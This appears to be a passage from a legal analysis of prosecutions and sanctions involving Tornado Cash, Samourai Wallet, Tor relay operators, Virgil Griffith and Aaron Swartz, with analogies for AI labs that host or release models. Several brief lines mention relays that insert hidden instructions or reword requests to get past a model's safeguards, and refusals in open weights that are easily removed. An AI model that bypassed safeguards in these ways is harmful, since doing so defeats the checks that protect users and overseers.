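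The two men also wrote much worse things than anything in the main evidence against Storm. Prosecutors quoted a message in which Rodriguez called mixing "money laundering for bitcoin". Hill had recommended Samourai on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to clean dirty bitcoin. As in Storm's case, the government dropped the registration theory and kept the theory that the defendants knowingly transmitted criminal money, according to Raymond and Akbari (2025), in *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*.

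Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty on 30 July 2025 to conspiracy under section 1960, and prosecutors dropped the money-laundering charge. In November the judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years, the maximum, and Hill to four.

| | Bitcoin Fog | Samourai Wallet | Tornado Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could spend the coins | The mixer, once users deposited them | Users | Users |
| What the defendants ran | The whole service | The server that arranged the mixing | The website and its paid connections |
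| Income | Fees | Fees | Sales of TORN |
| Contact with criminals | Ran on the darknet | Promoted the product to people with dirty money | Knew of thefts; no proven agreement with a thief |
| Result | Jury conviction, upheld on appeal; 12 years and 6 months | Guilty pleas; five and four years | Conviction on one count; motion for acquittal pending |

The Samourai pleas show that prosecutors can obtain long sentences against developers who never had custody of users' money. Neither man challenged the government's reading of section 1960 in an appeal court, so the pleas don't establish that the reading is right. If Failla upholds Storm's conviction and he appeals, his case could produce the first appellate opinion on whether that reading is right for a mixer without custody.

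### The Justice Department's policy and the bills in Congress

In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop regulating digital assets through criminal cases. His memo discouraged charges against mixers for what their users did, and against people who had unwittingly broken registration rules. It still allowed prosecution when a defendant knew about a registration requirement and wilfully ignored it, and it did not exclude (b)(1)(C) cases. The prosecutors in New York could therefore drop part of one count against Storm, say they were following the memo, and still take him to trial.

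Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, went further two weeks after the verdict, telling an industry audience that merely writing code without ill intent was not a crime. He said the department would not approve new (b)(1)(C) charges over software that was truly decentralised and only automated transactions between users, if no third party had custody and control of their assets.

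If the department had applied that policy in 2023, Storm would have had a good argument against the count on which the jury convicted him. But Galeotti spoke of new charges, and the government has continued with the old ones. Lawyers could also dispute whether a project with a founder-run website meets his conditions, as Arad's treatment of Tornado Cash shows. A later administration can withdraw the policy, and prosecutors usually have five years to bring a federal case, which may be longer than the officials who made the policy stay in office.

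Congress could give developers firmer protection. In July 2025 the House passed the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency markets bill with a clause to stop regulators from treating developers who do not control users' assets as money transmitters. The Senate's October 2025 draft also had a provision on developer protections, Cryptonewz (2025) reports. Another House bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would narrow section 1960 to people who control customers' money. The lawyers at Storm's hearing in April 2026 were still arguing about the existing statute.

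The wording of these bills matters because failing to register and transmitting criminal funds are separate offences. A clause that only says developers need not register would repeat what prosecutors conceded in May 2025, and a jury convicted Storm anyway. To prevent a similar case, Congress would also have to require control of the funds under (b)(1)(C). Prosecutors could still charge money laundering or sanctions conspiracies.

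### The limited lesson for people who run AI models

Section 1960 covers money transmitting businesses, and a laboratory does not become one by publishing weights or answering questions. It might have to consider the law if it ran an AI agent that moved customers' money between accounts. For other AI services, federal law has no equivalent offence of running a business while knowing that some of its traffic is criminal. Prosecutors would generally have to prove aiding and abetting or a conspiracy to commit some other crime. Those charges are closer to the two counts on which Storm's jury deadlocked than to the one on which it convicted him.

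The evidence from Storm's trial applies to AI releases more readily than the statute does. The government concentrated on what he and his partners could still do in 2022: pay Infura, redesign the website, change the relayer system, screen users and respond to victims. Nobody claimed he could have fixed the unchangeable pools by then. A company that hosts an AI model makes similar choices every day.

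Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights and also sells access through an endpoint, a connection that other programs use to send the model requests. A bank reports that fraudsters are using the model to write fake emails to its customers. If the fraudsters are using the endpoint rather than a downloaded copy, the laboratory may be able to identify their account, read their requests and cut them off. If it does none of this and keeps billing the account, it has specific knowledge, a simple remedy and income from that customer. Storm's prosecutors had no comparable evidence that he could stop a known thief from using Tornado Cash and chose not to.

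A free demonstration page is somewhere in between. It earns no fees and may keep few records, but its owner can still close it or add a filter. If the owner adds a weak filter, a prosecutor might later use the "window dressing" argument against it. A short note written when the filter was added, explaining what it can catch and why the owner did not use a stricter one, would make that argument less convincing.

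Routine maintenance is the least settled part of the comparison. Under the theory Arad seemed to defend in April, a host that knew about some fraud and then made its model faster for everyone would be helping the fraudsters. Failla was dismissive of that argument at the hearing but has not ruled on it. A host also has a defense that Storm lacked, because one AI customer's ordinary use does not hide another's crime the way clean coins hide stolen ones.

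## Sanctions on software and the Dutch Tornado Cash conviction

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev two days after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. By then nobody could change or switch off the mixer's pools. A US appeals court later ruled that the Treasury therefore could not sanction the pools, while a Dutch court held Pertsev responsible for choosing to make them that way.

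### How a sanctions listing works

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) decides whom to list. Listing someone freezes their property in the United States and bars Americans from paying them, working for them or accepting goods or services from them. The ban also covers companies that are at least half owned by listed parties. OFAC can license particular dealings, and the statute exempts a few kinds of dealings.

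OFAC can impose a civil penalty on someone who didn't know they were dealing with a listed party. In 2025 the maximum was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was larger. OFAC considers how careful the person was, and often sends only a warning. A breach is a crime only if it is wilful, and the maximum sentence is 20 years. Since April 2024 the government has had ten years to bring either kind of case.

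The exemption that matters most to authors covers "information or informational materials" in any format, whether free or for sale. In 2020 federal judges relied on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A finished book clearly qualifies, but OFAC's regulations exclude material that did not fully exist when the deal was made, which rules out work made to order. In 2011 the Third Circuit accepted that limit when it upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had sold Iranian companies a software database and tailored advice on making chemicals.

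### The listing of August 2022

The U.S. Treasury (2022) said criminals had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group. The $7 billion appears to include honest users' money. The Dutch court later traced ether worth $2.2 billion to crime and said this was almost 30% of all the ether deposited, which implies total deposits of a little over $7 billion.

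OFAC's official notice (2022) listed Tornado Cash under the heading "Entity", followed by a website and a series of Ethereum addresses. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), instead described this as the first listing of a software protocol that was not an entity.

Companies reacted within hours. GitHub, where most open-source developers publish their work, took down the project's code and suspended the founders' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar, froze the coins held at listed addresses. Someone also sent small amounts of ether through the mixer to celebrities, who could not refuse it and so had technically received property from a sanctioned source. The Treasury later said it would not prioritize such cases.

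Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had used the code to teach students about privacy technology. Represented by EFF, he put a copy back on GitHub later that month. On 13 September, the Treasury published guidance that Americans could copy the code, post it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, "absent additional facts". They could not use the mixer for transactions. GitHub then restored the project's code.

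Green's experience is reassuring about teaching and republication, but the Treasury's assurance came five weeks after the sanctions, and only as guidance that it could have withdrawn. GitHub had also removed more than the Treasury required. A host that can be penalized even when it is not at fault has little reason to wait for clarification, so researchers can lose access to lawful code even if no one has accused them of wrongdoing.

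### Why unchangeable code was not property

Six users sued the Treasury. One, Tyler Almeida, had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. The users lost in the trial court and appealed, arguing only that OFAC had exceeded its powers, so the appeals court did not consider whether the listing violated the First Amendment.

On 26 November 2024, Judge Willett (2024) ruled for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, writing for a three-judge appeal panel. The statute allows the government to block "property", which he read in its ordinary sense as something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody had been able to stop anyone from using the pools since 2020, when more than 1,100 people took part in the procedure that removed the founders' control over them. At least twenty of the listed contracts were unchangeable as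 a result.

The Treasury cited its own regulations, which define property to include "contracts of any nature" and "services of any nature". Willett answered that a contract needs two parties and that a user of the pools deals only with software. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes an offer to anyone with a coin. But a vending machine, unlike the pools, has an owner who can restock or unplug it. Willett also held that a service involves human effort, whereas the pools were tools people used to provide one.

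The Treasury also argued that the project had an ownership-like interest because it made money from mixing, much as an author profits from a copyright. Willett replied that any fees came from the changeable relayer registry, not the pools. The government had no evidence that any foreign national had locked up tokens to collect those fees.

Willett's argument about ownership is stronger than his observation that North Korea could still use the pools despite the sanctions. Sanctions often work by keeping Americans away from a target, even if they cannot stop it from operating. Here they could also have made the mixer less useful to thieves by driving away other users. But these effects are a reason for Congress to change the statute, and Willett accepted that leaving uncontrollable technology outside it has real downsides.

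### What the ruling left open

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. In a statement quoted in WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025), it said it had used its "discretion" in view of novel legal and policy issues. On the same day, the U.S. Treasury (2025) told the trial court that the case was now moot, meaning nothing was left to decide. The users wanted a judgment because the Treasury, having delisted Tornado Cash voluntarily, could list it again. They got one on 28 April, when the trial judge declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. A separate challenge by Coin Center in the Eleventh Circuit ended that July without a ruling on the merits.

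In its court filing, the Treasury stressed that the appeal ruling was narrow, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* (2025). DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025) reports that the delisting covered the website and the contracts but not co-founder Roman Semenov. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he remained deeply concerned about hacking by North Korea and would keep monitoring transactions that might benefit the country, according to Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025).

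| Possible target | Position after *Van Loon* |
|---|---|
| Unchangeable contract | Not property that OFAC can block, in the Fifth Circuit; no binding ruling elsewhere |
| Changeable contract | Undecided, but Willett's reasoning suggests that its operator may own it |
| The project as an "entity" | The court took no position |
| A foreign developer | OFAC can still list the person; Semenov stayed on the list |
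| Source code as something to read or teach | Treasury guidance allowed this even while the listing was in force |

Sanctioning a developer can damage a project almost as much as sanctioning its code. Americans may read what a sanctioned person has published, but paying that person or working for them can violate sanctions. In an open-source project, it may be unclear whether fixing a bug helps the public or the sanctioned developer.

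### Virgil Griffith and the limit on advice

Virgil Griffith, an American researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, asked the State Department for permission to attend an April 2019 cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang. The department refused, and he went anyway. Prosecutors said North Korean officials had approved his presentation, which covered how smart contracts could benefit the country, including in nuclear negotiations with the United States. He and others answered questions from an audience he understood to include government employees. The FBI arrested him that November, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

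Griffith's lawyers argued that his talk was general and covered material anyone could find online, so it was exempt information and protected speech. In January 2021 Judge Kevin Castel refused to dismiss the charge. The government argued that Griffith had agreed to provide a service. Unlike a textbook, which is the same for every reader, a talk is a service to its audience when the speaker prepares it for them and answers their questions, even if every fact in it is public.

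The evidence that Griffith acted wilfully went beyond the talk. After the conference he discussed moving cryptocurrency between North and South Korea, and his messages showed that he knew this would violate the sanctions. He also tried to recruit other Americans to go. He pleaded guilty in September 2021, as his trial was about to start, and Castel sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. Castel later reduced the prison term to 56 months.

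Because Griffith pleaded guilty, no appeal court decided whether the talk would have been a crime without the plans that followed it. But his case gives AI researchers good reason to separate publishing from advising particular people. Iranian officials may read a public paper on jailbreaks without its author doing anything for them, but an author who flies to Tehran to help them apply the method takes a legal risk, even though the method is already public.

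### The conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Investigators found Pertsev through his GitHub work on Tornado Cash, which he did not deny, according to heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*. On 14 May 2024 a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. It also confiscated his Porsche and cryptocurrency worth about €1.9 million, according to the District Court of Oost-Brabant's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), an English summary of the judgment.

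The full judgment of the Court of East Brabant (2024), the same court under its English name, concerns 535,809 ether, worth about $1.2 billion, from 36 thefts. Prosecutors had counted only publicly reported thefts of more than $5 million. The judges reached their verdict in four steps.

1. Breaking the link between a deposit and a withdrawal conceals where money came from and who has it. Dutch law treats concealment as laundering even if the person who does it never controls the money. The lack of custody, which is central to Storm's defence, therefore did not help Pertsev.
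2. Tornado Cash itself did the concealing, so it was more than a tool in the hands of its users. A thief who used it might be guilty of laundering the same coins in another way.
3. Pertsev, Storm and Semenov had conceived, built and operated Tornado Cash, and it worked as they had designed it. The pools were unchangeable because the founders had chosen to make them so, which meant that Pertsev could not use this as an excuse.
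4. Pertsev had "conditional intent", which means knowingly accepting a significant chance of a result. It resembles the indirect intent that Austrian law requires for aiding a crime.

The defence said the founders had handed the project over to its community in December 2020, but the judges did not believe the transfer was real. The founders and a few investors had received 30% of the voting tokens, and the team had kept turnout low by not announcing new proposals on public channels. It had made at least one change without consulting the community. The tokens also gave Pertsev a financial interest in other people's use of the mixer.

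As evidence of intent, the judges cited Pertsev's chats and official warnings about mixers from as early as 2014. The three founders knew about the Ronin theft before almost $450 million of the stolen ether passed through the pools in April and May 2022. Pertsev's phone contained requests for help from police and victims, for which the team had drafted a standard reply saying it could do nothing. He kept working on the project until his arrest.

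Pertsev pointed to two safeguards. One was an optional tool that let users prove where their coins had come from, which thieves could ignore. The other was the website's screening tool, which he admitted he had known beforehand would not stop hackers. The judges gave him no credit for either. They also gave no weight to legal advice that American rules for financial businesses did not apply to the project, because a person who has no duty to screen customers can still launder money.

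The evidence is strong that Pertsev knew about the thefts and carried on. The judges are less convincing when they call the mixer "inherently intended for criminals". By their own figures, they had not traced about 70% of the ether to any crime, though they thought some of it might have come from crimes other than hacking.

The timing is also a problem, because Pertsev helped write the pools in 2019 and gave up control of them in 2020, two years before the Ronin theft. Hertoghs advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024), a commentary from a Dutch law firm, asks how specific a developer's knowledge must be and how it must relate to his concrete acts. The judges treated Pertsev's involvement as a single course of conduct lasting more than two years. They therefore did not need to match a particular theft with a particular act, but it is unclear how much of the verdict depends on the original code and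 how much on his later work.

### The same code in two legal systems

| | Fifth Circuit, *Van Loon* | Dutch court, Pertsev |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Are the pools property that the Treasury can block? | Did a developer launder money? |
| What the pools are | Tools that people use in a mixing service | The means by which the founders laundered money |
| Why it matters that nobody can change them | Nobody can own them | The founders chose this and answer for it |
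| Money | No proof that the project earned anything from the pools | Tokens gave Pertsev an interest in the mixer's use |

These rulings can both be right, because a person can be responsible for something that nobody owns. Someone who releases a poisonous gas is still to blame for it, even though nobody owns the cloud. Coin Center (2025) conceded a similar point in an expert opinion for Pertsev's own appeal, writing that the legal issues in its sanctions lawsuit and his criminal case were "completely different". His lawyer had been more hopeful the day after the *Van Loon* ruling, when she called it relevant and said she would consider using parts of it, according to DL News' *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from ‘relevant’ Tornado Cash ruling*. The ruling may not help much, since the Dutch judges already accepted that the pools were unstoppable.

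The criminal cases against Storm and Pertsev make a better comparison. American prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to commit crimes, while the Dutch judges treated Pertsev as one of the people who laundered the money. Accepting a significant chance of a crime was enough to convict Pertsev, but American law normally requires more to convict someone of aiding a crime. The courts differed most on missing safeguards. Judge Failla was uneasy about convicting Storm over their absence, but the Dutch judges said that if Pertsev had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built in a way to do so.

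### The appeal

Pertsev has appealed, and he left detention in early 2025 to prepare his case. *Pertsev Appeal* (L33tz, 2025) describes a preliminary hearing that year, based on one attendee's recollection. Pertsev's new lawyers challenged the evidence that the money came from crime. They objected that prosecutors had used press reports to prove the thefts, and that some of the incidents might not be crimes under Dutch law. They also said that the sums they found on the blockchain did not match the government's, and asked to examine Chainalysis's tracing software.

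Another dispute concerned whether thieves had used the website, which the founders could still change, or had gone straight to the pools. The prosecution's evidence reportedly came from 123 records that a single relayer had collected over a week, a small sample for judging how people used the whole system. The dispute may not matter if the appeal court agrees that Pertsev was also responsible for the unchangeable pools, but it could become important if the court holds him responsible only for what he could still control.

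Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, also attacks the trial court's central idea. In DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026), she argues that the court treated the code as a criminal actor, and that nobody would raid a car factory because someone had used a car to escape from a robbery. Her comparison leaves out that the founders kept working on Tornado Cash after they knew about the thefts. She has a better point when she asks whether someone must answer "in eternity" for code that cannot change. The charge covered only the period up to Pertsev's arrest, but the judges' reasoning about design has no obvious end date. By mid-2026 the appeal court had not set a hearing date, and the moderator of de Boer's panel hoped for a hearing in 2027.

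### Answering for the release of weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control as completely as the Tornado Cash founders did in 2020. Under the Dutch court's reasoning, this loss of control would not be a defence if someone later misused the model, because the developer could have kept the model on its own servers or given access only to vetted researchers. A court could therefore ask what the developer knew at release and why it rejected those alternatives.

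The rest of the Dutch reasoning is harder to apply to AI models. Laundering includes the act of concealment, which the pools performed automatically. A model that writes a fraudulent email has not defrauded anyone, because a person still has to send it and a victim has to believe it. A Dutch prosecutor would therefore more naturally accuse the developer of helping with the fraud. That charge requires that the developer intended both the help and the crime, although conditional intent can be enough. The chance of crime would also be harder to show for a general-purpose model than for a mixer that received almost 30% of its ether from known thefts.

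The judgment's treatment of safeguards should worry AI developers most. The judges gave Pertsev no credit for a screening tool that he knew would not stop hackers. A laboratory that knows how easily others can remove its model's refusals could expect similar treatment if it cited those refusals as proof of good intentions. It would do better to rely on evidence of how dangerous the model is, such as tests showing that it gives a criminal little help even without safeguards.

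The laboratory's conduct after release would matter too. The judges said that Pertsev could have stopped promoting the mixer and warned people about its misuse. A laboratory can do both after releasing weights. If it learns that fraudsters rely on its model and still releases a version better at what they use it for, its position is closer to Pertsev's.

*Van Loon* offers an open-weight developer limited protection from sanctions. The developer still owns its copy of the weights and usually licenses them, so a court might find that the weights can be owned even if nobody can control the copies on other people's computers. OFAC could also avoid the question by listing the company instead of the weights. If it listed a Chinese laboratory, Americans could not pay for the laboratory's hosted model or work for the laboratory. Whether they could still download its free weights would depend partly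 on whether a court treated the file as exempt information or as a product from a listed company.

The guidance that protected Green would not settle that question. It let Americans read and teach the code but not use the pools. That distinction is workable for source code but fits weights much less well, because a researcher usually has to run a model to study it.

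## Tor: developers left alone, relay operators pursued

Like the founders of Tornado Cash, Tor's developers built a tool that makes people's activity hard to trace, and kept improving it after they learned that criminals used it. In more than twenty years, no government is known to have charged any of them for that work. Police have pursued the volunteers who run Tor's relays, largely because of how the network handles internet addresses.

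### How onion routing works

Every request to a website carries the sender's internet protocol (IP) address so that the site can reply. Police investigating an online crime often start by asking an internet provider which customer was using that address. Tor hides the sender's address from the site by sending the request through three relays.

1. The user's Tor program picks an entry relay, a middle relay and an exit relay from a public directory, and agrees a separate encryption key with each.
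2. It wraps the request in three layers of encryption, like the skins of an onion.
3. The entry relay removes the outer layer, which reveals only where the middle relay is. It knows the user's address but not which site the user wants.
4. The middle relay removes the next layer and learns only where the exit relay is.
5. The exit relay removes the last layer and contacts the website. It knows the site but not the user.

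Tor traffic reaches a website from the exit relay's IP address. If a stranger uses Tor to post a threat, the address in the site's records leads to the person who runs the exit relay. Operators of entry and middle relays face less risk because the site never receives their addresses.

Tor can also hide the location of a website, and drug markets on the darknet rely on this feature.

### From a Navy laboratory to a nonprofit

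Three researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory, David Goldschlag, Michael Reed and Paul Syverson, invented onion routing in the mid-1990s to protect government communications. If only the Navy had used the network, any connection from it would have been recognizable as the Navy's, so its users needed to hide among strangers, as depositors in Tornado Cash's pools did. Syverson then worked with two programmers, Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, on Tor, which opened to the public in 2002 as free software. In 2006 the developers founded a nonprofit, the Tor Project, to maintain it. The State Department and other US agencies have paid for much of its work, alongside private donors.

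The developers still have some control over the network. According to EFF, they can refuse to list a relay in their directory or remove one for any reason, but they cannot prevent people from using relays for illegal activity.

The Tor Project has rarely faced legal action. There is no known ruling against it in the Texas revenge-porn suit. Russia blocked its website in December 2021.

### The cases against relay operators

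Weber's is the only one of these cases in which running a relay was clearly part of the alleged offence.

| Operator | What the authorities were investigating | Part the relay played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Weber, Austria, 2012–14 | Child abuse images | Part of the alleged offence, together with his statements | Convicted of aiding |
| A couple in Seattle, 2016 | Illegal traffic from their address | Led police to them | Home searched by mistake |
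| Dmitry Bogatov, Russia, 2017–18 | Posts calling for riots | Led police to him | Case closed |
| Zwiebelfreunde, Germany, 2018 | The authors of a far-left blog | Incidental | Court ruled the search unlawful |
| Artikel 5 e.V., Germany, 2024 | Traffic from its exit relay | Led police to the association | No hardware seized |
| Conrad Rockenhaus, United States, 2025 | Alleged breaches of supervised release | Disputed | Jailed |

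Weber's case began with a mistake about who had sent the traffic. Police searched his home in November 2012 and took 20 computers and other devices, with about 100 terabytes of storage. iTnews' *Tor exit node operator raided by police* quotes his blog, where he wrote that police suspected him of sharing and possibly producing child abuse images, and that he could face six to ten years in prison. Investigators then found the chat messages that supported a different charge, helping other people distribute such images.

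Reports differ on why the court convicted Weber. The Local, a news site, reported that the court thought it enough that he knew criminals could use his relay. Read literally, that would make almost every exit operator in Austria a criminal. But the same article quotes Maximilian Schubert of the Austrian internet providers' association, who said the decision depended heavily on Weber's own statements, which the court saw as encouragement. *Tor Exit Operator convicted in Austrian lower court* (Btfsplk, 2014), a post to a Tor mailing list, passes on Austrian press reports of another statement. When someone at a conference reportedly asked Weber whether he knew that people could use Tor to distribute such images, he replied with an obscenity that he didn't care.

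Schubert's account is more convincing, because it explains why the prosecutor needed the messages. It also fits what happened afterwards. In *Tor Exit Operator convicted in Austrian lower court*, MacLemon (2014) described a meeting with Weber's lawyer and a lawyer from the providers' association, and concluded that running a relay was still legal in Austria. By December 2015 a public university in Linz had its own exit relay, which Hörmanseder (2015) described in some technical detail in *Implementierung des Tor-Exit-Nodes an der JKU*. Weber's court costs and legal fees still came to €30,000. The Local also reports that he got a lighter sentence for waiving his right to appeal, which may be one reason no higher court cleared up the confusion.

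Bogatov, a mathematics teacher, ran an exit relay from his home in Moscow. Police arrested him in April 2017 over online posts that urged people to riot on Red Square, IBTimes UK (2017) reported. He denied writing them. His IP address was the only evidence against him, according to Meduza's *Freedom for a Tor-loving Russian mathematician* (2018). A judge first ruled that the charges were not serious enough to keep him in detention, and investigators responded by adding a more serious one, EFF wrote at the time. Someone using the suspect forum account told a journalist that he was not Bogatov.

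Bogatov spent more than three months in detention and then months under house arrest. Investigators closed the case without a trial in May 2018 after concluding that he had committed no crime, although The Moscow Times' *Russia's Tor Node Administrator Acquitted of Terrorism Charges* (2018) calls the outcome an acquittal. The charges concerned the posts. Police suspected him because of the relay, which was also the basis of his defence.

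On 20 June 2018, German police searched the homes of board members of Zwiebelfreunde, an association that runs Tor relays. They also searched the Augsburg offshoot of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The club reported that police treated the board members as witnesses but took their computers and storage media. Police were looking for the people who wrote a blog that used an email service called Riseup, for which Zwiebelfreunde collected donations. A Munich court later ruled the search unlawful, according to PortSwigger's *Was the search at Zwiebelfreunde a misunderstanding of Tor*.

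A police raid on another German association, Artikel 5 e.V., did concern its exit relay. In August 2024, armed police spent an hour and a half in a private living room and left with little more than billing paperwork. The association wrote in *Another police raid in Germany* (2024) that officials had claimed in their paperwork that the search could help identify Tor users. A relay keeps no records that would normally make this possible. Police had searched the association once before, in 2017. The association said it would challenge the 2024 warrant, but no result has been reported.

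The main American dispute from 2025 is much harder to classify. Conrad Rockenhaus, who had run an exit relay, went to jail over alleged breaches of his supervised release, including missed restitution payments and the use of an unauthorised phone. In *(JAILED) U.S. Tor Operator Persecuted by FBI After Refusing Decrypt Requests* (2025), a discussion among relay operators, his wife argues that the jailing was retaliation. She also says his original prosecution began only after he refused to help the FBI decrypt traffic from his relay. Another participant read the court file and thought the case had very little to do with Tor. No court is known to have accepted her account, and he could have committed the alleged breaches without running a relay.

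No reported prosecution from 2025 or 2026 was for running a relay. In November 2026 the FBI announced 354 arrests in an operation it named TorNado. King (2026), in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*, counts six of the arrests in Austria and 41 in Germany, and describes the targets as darknet drug traffickers, not relay operators.

### Why the law on carriers did not prevent searches

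Weber compared himself to a post office, which delivers letters without opening them. American and European law both accept a version of that argument.

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Act protects online services from many claims over what other people say through them. It does not affect any federal criminal statute, as the U.S. Code's *Title 47* makes clear. Section 512(a) of the copyright statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, protects services that pass on other people's material from paying damages for infringement. To qualify, a service has to meet five conditions:

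- someone else starts the transmission;
- the process is automatic, and the service does not select the material;
- the service does not choose who receives it;
- it keeps no copy that outsiders can normally reach, and none for longer than the transmission needs;
- it does not change the content.

A Tor relay seems to meet all five. But the statute also requires a policy for cutting off repeat infringers, and a relay has no accounts to close. EFF thinks relay operators should qualify, though no court had decided the point when EFF last reviewed its guidance. The question matters less since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling for the internet provider Cox, because someone running an ordinary relay neither encourages infringement nor caters to it.

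European protection is broader in that it covers criminal as well as civil liability. The EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) protects a "mere conduit" that does not start a transmission, choose its receiver, or select or change its content. An earlier directive already contained the same rule when Weber was on trial. Husovec thought an exit relay clearly qualified, but could not tell from the reporting whether the court had considered the point.

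The protection ends if the operator deliberately collaborates with a user in something illegal. The Act's preamble gives the example of a service that advertises its suitability for illegal activities, which is close to what Weber wrote in his chats. The preamble also states that making users impossible to identify "should not in itself qualify as facilitating illegal activities", which would help an operator who had made no such statements. The Act might not protect volunteers, however, because it covers services normally provided for payment, and relays are free.

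These liability rules do not prevent a search, because police search long before anyone decides who is liable. Police generally need grounds to believe that a place contains evidence, and the person who lives there may be innocent. The Digital Services Act does not change national criminal procedure. In Seattle, police knew how Tor worked and that the couple ran an exit relay. According to Sophos, a police spokesperson said afterwards that running a relay did not rule out involvement in the crime. That is true, but it is a weak reason to search a home, because the relay makes the address very poor evidence of who sent the traffic.

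EFF recommends that police check whether an address belongs to an exit relay before they apply for a warrant. It advises operators to put the relay in a commercial data centre, give it a separate IP address and label that address as a Tor exit. It also warns them not to read the traffic, since monitoring it could break wiretap laws. An operator who monitors traffic to catch criminals may therefore be breaking the law.

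### Why Tor's developers fared better than Tornado Cash's

No court has ruled that Tor's developers are safe from prosecution, and prosecutors do not normally explain why they didn't bring a case. The possible explanations for why relay operators were pursued and developers were not have no legal force.

The most persuasive explanation is that Tor does nothing the law specially regulates. No American statute requires a licence to pass on web traffic, and hiding where a web request came from is not in itself an offence, whereas hiding the source of stolen money can be. The PGP case supports this, because Zimmermann also gave his program away for the public good and still faced an investigation under the export rules. Those rules had loosened by the time Tor opened to the public in 2002.

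Money probably mattered too, because Tor charges no fees and its grants do not grow when more criminals use it, whereas Tornado Cash's founders held tokens that could gain value as the mixer became more popular.

The effect of government support is harder to assess. A prosecutor who charged Tor's developers would have had to explain why the State Department was funding them, and defence lawyers could have called its officials as witnesses. Soldiers, diplomats and police officers can also use Tor for their work. These facts may well have discouraged American prosecutors, but public funding is not a general defence to a crime, and it did not protect the couple in Seattle.

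The Tor Project has also spent years explaining its software to police. This may have prevented some misunderstandings, but it is probably the weakest explanation for why Tor's developers were left alone. When police ask who used the network, the developers have to answer that they have no way of knowing, much as the Tornado Cash team told victims that it could not recover their coins. The victims' requests were more damaging because they concerned particular thefts, and anyone could trace the stolen coins into Tornado Cash's pools on a public blockchain. Tor's traffic leaves no comparable public record.

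Tor's developers can remove relays from their directory, whereas Tornado Cash's founders had no control over the pools after May 2020. Lack of control therefore does not explain why Tor's developers were left alone and Tornado Cash's founders were prosecuted.

### Hosting a model or passing on requests

An AI researcher can end up in a relay operator's position by running a service that strangers use, such as a model hosted at a public endpoint or a relay that forwards people's requests to a company's model. No court has applied the rules on carriers to either service, so the entries about them are inferences.

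| | Tor exit relay | Relay to another company's model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content | Users and websites | Users and the company's model | Users and the researcher's model |
| What a complaint points to | The relay's address | The relay's address and usually the researcher's account | The endpoint's address |
| EU carrier protection | Probably | Possibly, if the relay changes nothing | Unlikely for the model's answers |

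The post office argument fits a hosted model poorly, because the model writes the reply. The Digital Services Act does not protect a provider from liability for its own information, and a court could easily treat the model's answers as the provider's own. Whether section 230 covers such answers in the United States is unsettled. Losing these protections would not by itself make the researcher guilty of a user's crime.

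The relay has a better claim to be a carrier, but it can easily lose that claim by changing the content, for example by adding hidden instructions to each request or rewording requests to get past the model's safeguards. Even a relay that only forwards text differs from Tor, because it normally uses the researcher's own account with the company, under terms that may forbid sharing.

Suppose a university group runs a free relay so that journalists can question a commercial model without revealing their names to the company. A stranger uses it to draft blackmail letters, and the company reports the group's account to the police. The group is then in Bogatov's position, because someone else's words have been traced to it. It would be less likely to lose its research computers if the relay ran on a separate server in the university's data centre, under an account used for nothing else. The group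 could also publish a page that explains the service and lists a contact for abuse reports.

Records of who sent each request might clear the group within a day, but they would also expose the journalists, and police could demand them in other cases. The group could reasonably decide to keep none. In Europe it could point out that anonymity alone does not count as facilitating crime. That argument would be much weaker if a member had told a stranger in a chat that the relay was ideal for blackmail.

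## Aaron Swartz and the law on unauthorised access

Unlike people who run Tor relays on their own computers for strangers to use, Aaron Swartz used computers that belonged to others. Prosecutors relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access. The same law applies to AI researchers who test a model on a company's servers, and perhaps to those whose agents mistakenly break into a real company's systems during a test.

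### The downloads and the blocks

JSTOR is a nonprofit archive that sells universities access to academic journals. In 2010 Swartz could use it through Harvard, where he was a research fellow, but he downloaded the articles at MIT. Visitors could join MIT's network for up to 14 days a year by giving a name and an email address, and any computer on the network could use JSTOR.

On 24 September Swartz registered a new laptop under the name "Gary Host", according to the *Superseding Indictment* (U.S. District Court, District of Massachusetts, 2012). The next day the laptop began requesting articles faster than a person could type, although JSTOR limited downloads and banned automated ones. *Report to the President* (Abelson, Diamond and colleagues, 2013), a review of the case commissioned by MIT, explains that the laptop deleted JSTOR's cookie after each download, which made one machine look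 like thousands.

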